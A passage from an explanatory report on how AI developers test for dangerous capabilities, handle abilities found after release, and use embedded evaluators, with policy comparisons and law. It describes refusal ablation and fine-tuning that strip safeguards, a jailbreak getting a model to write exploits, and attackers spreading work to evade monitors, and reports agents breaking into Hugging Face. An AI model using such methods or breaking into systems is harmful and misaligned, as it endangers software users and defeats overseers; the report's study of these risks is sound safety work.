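The policy also required researchers to test versions without safety training, with enough resources to show what realistic attackers could achieve, and to consider scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting. They had to forecast informally how much further training and elicitation would raise the results before the next round of tests. If a model was just below a threshold, the official in charge of the policy could limit the next training step to less than the usual fourfold increase. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

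Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. It requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models, and on internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Between reports, the company must publish an analysis of an individual model when it releases one that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The policy has no trigger based on compute or elicitation gains.

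The new text is stronger in one way on unexpected abilities that come from larger training runs, because it requires Anthropic to report on powerful models that it never sells. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a review before internal deployment and lists sudden change with scale as a limitation of its analysis.

The new policy text is weaker on elicitation. If a better scaffold for an old model appears between reports, the policy doesn't require Anthropic to do anything until the next report. That report must present evidence about the old model's abilities, but the policy doesn't require new tests, and Anthropic promises "significant effort" without describing its methods. Anthropic may well test as hard as before, but the policy no longer requires it to.

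### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU code

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also dropped their fixed testing intervals from their 2025 frameworks. OpenAI's 2023 draft of its Preparedness Framework had called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework had aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The table compares Anthropic's current policy with OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's of September 2025 and the EU's code of practice of July 2025.

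| Document | When to test | How hard to try | When to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No fixed point, but a public risk analysis accompanies each significantly more capable release | No stated method | No trigger for better methods, though regular reports cover released models |
| OpenAI | Before releasing a frontier model, and for internal agents that substantially advance the frontier | Highest settings, best available scaffolds and a version that rarely refuses | After a major change in how people can use the model, or an unexpectedly large gain from an update |
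| Google DeepMind | Before the first outside release, with early-warning tests meant to flag a threshold before the next round | Suitable scaffolds and other enhancements | When a later version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better |
| EU code | Before sale in the EU, with lighter tests at trigger points the company sets in advance | State-of-the-art methods that at least match realistic misusers | When new tools, further training or more inference compute change the model's abilities materially |

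The EU code is the most complete of the four on elicitation. It asks for a safety margin that allows for both errors in the margin calculation, which are tests that draw out too little of a model's ability and improvements after the test. It also asks companies to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. OpenAI's framework is nearly as complete on method.

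OpenAI's practice doesn't fully match its own framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* says the company tests for dangerous abilities at the model's maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". That is the right setting to test, but under the framework the result is only a lower bound.

### Evaluators inside the companies

All four documents leave most of the judgement to the developer. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outsiders observe that judgement as "embedded evaluators" with access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this because outsiders have usually tested the final checkpoint shortly before release, which is too late to catch harm during internal use. Apollo gives the example of OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models,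 at a much earlier stage of development than a final test.

In principle, embedded evaluators can help with surprises from both larger training runs and abilities the tests missed. They can see a jump in abilities during training, and they can check whether the company's testers used weak methods.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) adds that Anthropic can't veto the conclusions they publish. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

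The company can still require redactions. In the first major report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted, so readers know it is missing, but they have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

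Access to confidential documents still gave METR information that the public lacked. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research much faster, though less than twice as fast. In a confidential version that METR read, the company said it was plausible that research was more than twice as fast. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends partly on a doubling in the pace of progress. Someone who read only the public text would have thought the company was further from that threshold than its own staff did.

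OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman also promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the resulting pilot as much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each receives what OpenAI thinks its assessment needs, which may include checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with staff.

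The pilots are short and have defined topics. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of the company's tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can conduct its own elicitation experiments within agreed limits.

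Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. According to Apollo's account of the terms, which he quotes, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly.

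These first assessments mainly cover whether models behave badly and whether monitors would notice. Whether OpenAI's tests understate a model's skill at hacking or biology is a separate question. None of the four has announced plans to rerun those tests with stronger methods, which would be the most direct check for an elicitation gap.

### Cost, delay, vague standards and voluntary rules

One round of thorough hacking tests costs nearly $180,000 in the earlier large-budget estimate. Evaluators cost more. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But $180,000 is less than 0.1% of the cost of a $200 million training run, so a leading company has little reason to object to the price of the tests themselves. A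 small developer has more reason to object, and could reasonably run the expensive tests only on models that come close to a threshold in cheap ones.

Delay is a more serious problem, because a strict deadline can make the tests worse. Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days past its three-month limit and used the extra time to improve its elicitation. Some of the tests still lacked basic methods such as chain-of-thought prompting. The company concluded that the short interval led to rushed work, so it doubled the interval to six months. This was sensible for elicitation but a poor choice for larger training runs, because abilities have more time to grow unnoticed between tests. Version 2.2 handled this well by splitting testing into two stages. The company used quick checks to decide whether a model had changed enough to need a full round, which could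 then take about a month.

Critics can also fairly complain that phrases such as "significantly more capable" and "appropriate scaffolding" allow a company to justify almost any test. Anthropic argues that precise rules go out of date. Its first policy required testers to use 1% of compute for elicitation and to establish the sixfold buffer. In one subject, the company ran tests that weren't designed to establish that buffer, and it later dropped both requirements because it didn't think the science was good enough to say how large a buffer should be. That uncertainty is a good reason not to fix the method years in advance, but a company should still describe what it did. A developer could choose its own methods and still publish the scaffold, the token budget, the fine-tuning and the later gain it allowed for, so that outsiders could judge whether the margin was reasonable.

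The strongest objection to voluntary rules is that a company can rewrite them when they become inconvenient. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.4 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise the policy, although many readers took it for a binding promise.

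Embedding evaluators doesn't remove the problem. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has close social ties to the company and too few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has. An evaluator that can't stop a release can still embarrass a company by publishing, and METR's disclosure about the redactions caused some embarrassment. But a company under commercial pressure may accept that and release the model anyway.

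Voluntary rules have been more useful as drafts for laws. According to GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the voluntary EU code use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of AI development. For the two sources of surprise, the most useful provisions to put into law would be the two triggers for retesting that Anthropic dropped from its own policy: a fourfold increase in effective compute and six months of new methods. A regulator can check whether a company retested at those points far more easily than whether it made a significant effort.

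## What can be done when a new ability is found after release?

In the first hacking example, M scored 10% before release and 35% a year later, after outside programmers built a better scaffold. Suppose the tasks involve finding software flaws, and one of the programmers has just posted the scaffold online. M is now past the 30% threshold and already has customers. The developer can still change who uses M and how if M is a closed model, meaning one that runs only on machines its developer controls, but not if it is an open-weight model.

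*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how the developer of a closed model should prepare for this. One of its imagined cases is close to M's. A company lets customers send more prompts per hour, which makes self-prompting agents practical for the first time. Journalists then discover that someone is using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company brings back a limit for everyone except listed safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, and keeps it for several months while it tracks down those responsible.

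### The first response with a closed model

M's developer has to find out whether the claim about the scaffold is true. A quick check could give M one attempt at each of 30 tasks. If M's true success rate were still 10%, it would solve nine or more tasks in about one of every 500 such checks, so nine successes would be good reason to act. But if the rate is now 35%, M would solve fewer than nine a little more than one time in five, so seven or eight successes wouldn't rule out the claim and should lead to more testing.

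The developer should also try the scaffold on M's predecessor and on other companies' models. If those models do just as well, restricting M won't achieve much.

The people most at risk are those who run or maintain software that M can now attack. O'Brien and colleagues recommend alerting government agencies, such as the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and other developers whose models may have the same problem. M's developer could also run the scaffold on widely used programs and privately report any flaws it finds to the maintainers. Describing the scaffold in a public warning would normally help attackers, but this scaffold is already public, so leaving out the description would do little to protect people.

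Meanwhile the developer can restrict M. The measures below come from O'Brien and colleagues, applied to this case.

| Measure | Effect on the scaffold | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Block attempts to find or exploit flaws | Block some defenders too |
| User checks | Limit security work to approved customers | Attackers may break into an approved account |
| Rate limits | Slow the search for flaws | Attackers can open more accounts |
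| Limits on tools, context length or fine-tuning | Remove something the scaffold needs | Break other customers' agents |
| Rollback to an older model | Removes the ability if the older model lacks it | The scaffold may work on the older model |
| Withdrawal | Ends all use through the developer | Every customer loses access |

Suppose the scaffold needs 50 million tokens to search one program, and the developer caps each account at 2 million a day. An attacker with one account would need 25 days per program, but an attacker with 100 accounts could search four programs a day. Rate limits therefore work better when the developer also checks who is opening the accounts.

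A lasting repair takes longer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that training a model with human feedback steers it away from dangerous answers without removing the ability, so a repaired M might still score 35% for anyone who gets past its protections. The developer therefore has to measure M's score with the scaffold but without the filter, and separately measure how often a skilled team can get past the filter. O'Brien and colleagues want a very strict standard for re-releasing a model found to be capable of causing a catastrophe, ideally with outside testers checking the repair.

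### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic took most of these steps in June 2026, although the cause was a way round a model's safeguards, not a new ability. On 9 June it had released the same underlying model as Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and as Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code that exploited one of them.

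On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A developer can limit a restriction to certain users only if it has already built a system for checking who they are.

Anthropic's own tests suggested that the danger was small, because several weaker models found the same flaws and every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and government researchers tested the old and new safeguards. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after almost three weeks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the US Commerce Secretary confirmed that the government had relaxed the controls.

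A failure rate of 1% can still matter, because an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic says the answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. A developer can also watch for repeated blocked attempts and close the account. However, the new filter flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

When the filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the flaws described in Amazon's report. That is acceptable if finding them is routine defensive work, as Anthropic argues. M's new ability is dangerous, so its developer would have to test the fallback model with the new scaffold before relying on it.

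Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company has since proposed a severity scale for such bypasses, based mainly on how much they let an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. In Anthropic's example, a bypass that got a model to find the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would be rated serious. The same bypass would get the lowest rating today because every scanner now detects that flaw.

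This is a sensible way to decide which findings are urgent, but if M and four competing models all gain the same dangerous ability from the same scaffold, each developer could use the other four as a reason to do nothing. The scale rates bypasses, not new abilities, so anyone who adapted it for M would need to count the total danger as well as the danger M adds.

### Where the response falls short

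All of this assumes that the developer notices the new ability. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent its models from breaking into Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI was testing those models in-house. Customers using M with the new scaffold would be harder to spot, because most of them would be programmers checking their own code.

Automatic monitoring helps less than its accuracy suggests, because attacks are rare. Suppose one session in 100,000 is an attack, and a monitor flags 95% of attacks and 0.5% of everything else. In a million sessions it would flag nine or ten attacks and about 5,000 innocent sessions. O'Brien and colleagues warn that staff who see so many false alarms start to ignore them, and that patient attackers can spread their work out so that no single event looks suspicious. Investigators also need records to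 search. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days for this purpose, and says the policy has lost it some goodwill with customers.

A model is harder to withdraw once customers depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses had built anything on them. M has been available for a year, and if a hospital or power company relies on it, a sudden shutdown could itself hurt people. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts that allow emergency restrictions and require safety-critical customers to keep a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. They also note that a cautious company may lose customers to a less cautious one.

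If thieves have copied M's parameters, none of the developer's restrictions apply to their copy. The scaffold can also work with models the developer never owned. Goemans and colleagues mention a Chinese state-sponsored group that built an elaborate scaffold around Claude Code in autumn 2025. Anthropic could cut off the group's accounts, but the group would keep its software and could connect it to another model.

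### The same discovery with an open-weight model

If M is an open-weight model, the developer can stop offering it for download but can't recall existing copies. The table compares the two cases.

| Step | Closed M | Open-weight M |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Test the scaffold and search records for misuse | Test the scaffold, with no view of private use |
| Notice | Warn agencies, software maintainers and all customers | Warn agencies and maintainers, and reach users through public notices |
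| Immediate limits | Restrict every user within hours | Restrict the developer's own service and ask other hosts to do the same |
| Repair | Apply a new filter to everyone | Publish a safer version that people can ignore |
| Retesting | Test the repair before restoring access | Use the results to protect software and plan the next release |

Most of the protection therefore has to come before release. OpenAI tried to provide it for gpt-oss through worst-case fine-tuning, in which its staff played a well-funded attacker. The model's biology scores rose substantially, partly because it stopped refusing, but its hacking scores hardly changed. After Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, its score on professional-level ones rose only slightly, within the margin of error. On five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Most failures came from general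 weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or stopping too early.

These results are less reassuring about a new scaffold than about fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues gave the model simple tools. They acknowledge that scaffolds dividing work among several agents have helped in other research. They tried three more methods, including one in which the model chose among several possible next steps, and none added more than four points.

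They also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. So many failures would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live network. But someone searching open-source code for flaws can fail without being noticed, and M's new scaffold is for that kind of work.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data could in principle leave fewer dangerous abilities for an attacker to bring out. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's data and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. After being trained to stop refusing requests, the model still did about as well on biology tests as OpenAI's o4-mini, which hadn't had the same reduction. Filtering would probably work even less well against the ability to find software flaws, because a model learns much of that skill from the same code that makes it a good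 programmer.

A developer can also delay publishing the parameters and offer the model through its own service first. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes a staged approach for a closed model, in which OpenAI planned a broad release of Astra but limited its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. If M's developer had waited six months before publishing the parameters, it would still have missed the scaffold, which took a year to appear. A longer delay would have caught it but also kept the model from legitimate users for longer. Any fixed delay misses scaffolds that people invent after it ends.

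### How much safeguards hide in larger open models

Many developers test open-weight models with their refusals intact, so the results provide little information about what an attacker could do with them. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of removing the safeguards. They used five sizes of Meta's Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

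They removed the safeguards in two ways. One was to fine-tune the model on 51 harmful requests with helpful answers. The other, called refusal ablation, finds a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with refusing and changes the parameters so that the model can't produce it. The researchers then calculated:

- Effective dangerous capability = accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects × share of dangerous requests the model answers
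- Safety gap = this figure without safeguards − this figure with them

Accuracy on biology rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the original models answered fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while some of the altered ones answered up to 95%. If the smallest and largest altered models both answered 95%, their scores (accuracy times the share of requests answered) would be 0.52 and 0.81. With the safeguards on, both would score below 0.05. The gap between the altered and original models therefore grows with size mainly because larger models are more accurate, and a test of the original models would miss almost all of that growth. Qwen2.5 models showed the same pattern.

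The finding is good evidence that larger models need testing without their refusals, but the numbers don't measure real danger. The accuracy questions are harmless ones about related knowledge, separate from the dangerous requests, so Dombrowski and colleagues never checked whether an answer to a dangerous request would work. A model that knew nothing but answered every request would still score 0.25 by guessing, because each question has four options. Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on harmless trivia questions, typically by 10 to 30 points, though refusal ablation didn't. The study covers two model families with fairly basic safeguards, and models built to resist tampering might show a smaller gap.

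The safety gap also leaves out most of the change in M, which came from a new scaffold that raised its test score. The gap measures the effect of removing refusals, which lets people use abilities the model already shows in tests. An open-weight developer has to allow for both new scaffolds and the removal of refusals.

### Hosting rules and stronger defences

Most people who use a large open-weight model rent computers to run it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that cloud companies check the identity of customers who rent a lot of computing power, such as new customers who want more than 1,000 chips for three months. They also want a direct line between cloud companies and law enforcement, so that someone can shut down harmful uses even when the model's developer has no control over them.

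These rules could stop a large operation but would miss many small ones. Dombrowski and colleagues had only eight chips for removing safeguards, far below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to eight chips would cover many ordinary businesses and researchers, and attackers could still use their own machines or a host in another country.

When nobody can withdraw the model, the remaining option is to make attacks less likely to work. For software, this means finding and fixing flaws before attackers use them, then getting people to install the fixes. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, and named hospitals and water treatment plants among the targets. M's developer can help by paying for the computing needed to search important software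 for flaws, but it can't make hospitals install the fixes.

### The case for openness

Open weights also help the people trying to find and fix these problems. Dombrowski and colleagues could measure the safety gap only because they had the parameters of Llama and Qwen, and they published their tools. With a closed model, outsiders can study only what the developer allows. When more people are looking, someone may also find and report a dangerous ability before an attacker finds it.

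An open-weight M has practical advantages for defenders. A bank can search its private code with M without sending that code to another company. No one can take away a model that defenders run themselves, whereas the suspension of Fable 5 cut off legitimate users along with everyone else.

Publishing a model's parameters is easier to justify when the new ability is finding software flaws than when it is making biological weapons. A maintainer can fix a software flaw once and send the fix to every user, while no comparable fix exists for a new pathogen. But attackers need only one machine that its owner hasn't updated. Defenders gain the advantage only if they run the scaffold early and install the fixes quickly, so developers should arrange for both before they publish the parameters.

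Wallace and colleagues, who supported releasing gpt-oss, caution that each developer can truthfully say its open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, but after ten such releases the total increase in danger may be large.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company, with help from AI, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, which the companies didn't name. The findings show that testing before release can give defenders a head start, though they aren't an example of a new ability in a released model.

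The new weaknesses are easy to confuse with two other sets of results. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview, which selected partners had been using since April. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other works on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use. The joint statement also says the new weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers.

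These weaknesses are in the mathematics, so restricting the models doesn't repair them, and someone else could find them. Repairing them means replacing the affected cryptography with newer standards, which the companies say don't share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. They also reported the weaknesses to the US government and agreed with officials on what to disclose. They limited access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and kept their methods secret. They are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop such attacks.

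Outsiders can't yet judge how serious the problem is. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two US government notices of 2 December. In one, the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In the other, three agencies, including the NSA, reported no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true if the danger is large but some way off. The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but outsiders can't check this because the companies won't publish exact discovery dates.

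That secrecy is reasonable while people are still replacing the old cryptography. M's developer couldn't keep M's scaffold secret, because it was already public when the developer learned of it.

### Whether the law requires a report before harm

Goemans and colleagues observe that the main rules in California, New York and the EU focus on how companies develop and release models. Most duties to report what happens after release apply only once an incident has occurred.

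Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would normally require a developer to report that a model scored higher with a new scaffold. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model or by tampering with or theft of its parameters. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Only this last kind of incident can occur before anyone gets hurt, and M hasn't deceived anyone. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline, but its reporting duty is also tied to safety incidents.

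The EU's AI Act similarly defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies that sign its code of practice must also update the report they give the regulator when new tools materially change a model's abilities. M's scaffold would probably qualify, although the company makes the initial decision about whether a change is material.

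In California or New York, then, M's developer could confirm the 35% score and legally tell no government agency until someone used M to cause serious harm. A better rule would require developers to report to the government once they confirm that a released model has crossed a capability threshold. The report could be confidential and due within days, so that software maintainers get help before more attackers learn of the scaffold. Developers might then avoid tests that would confirm a crossing, so the rule would also have to require them to investigate credible claims from outside.
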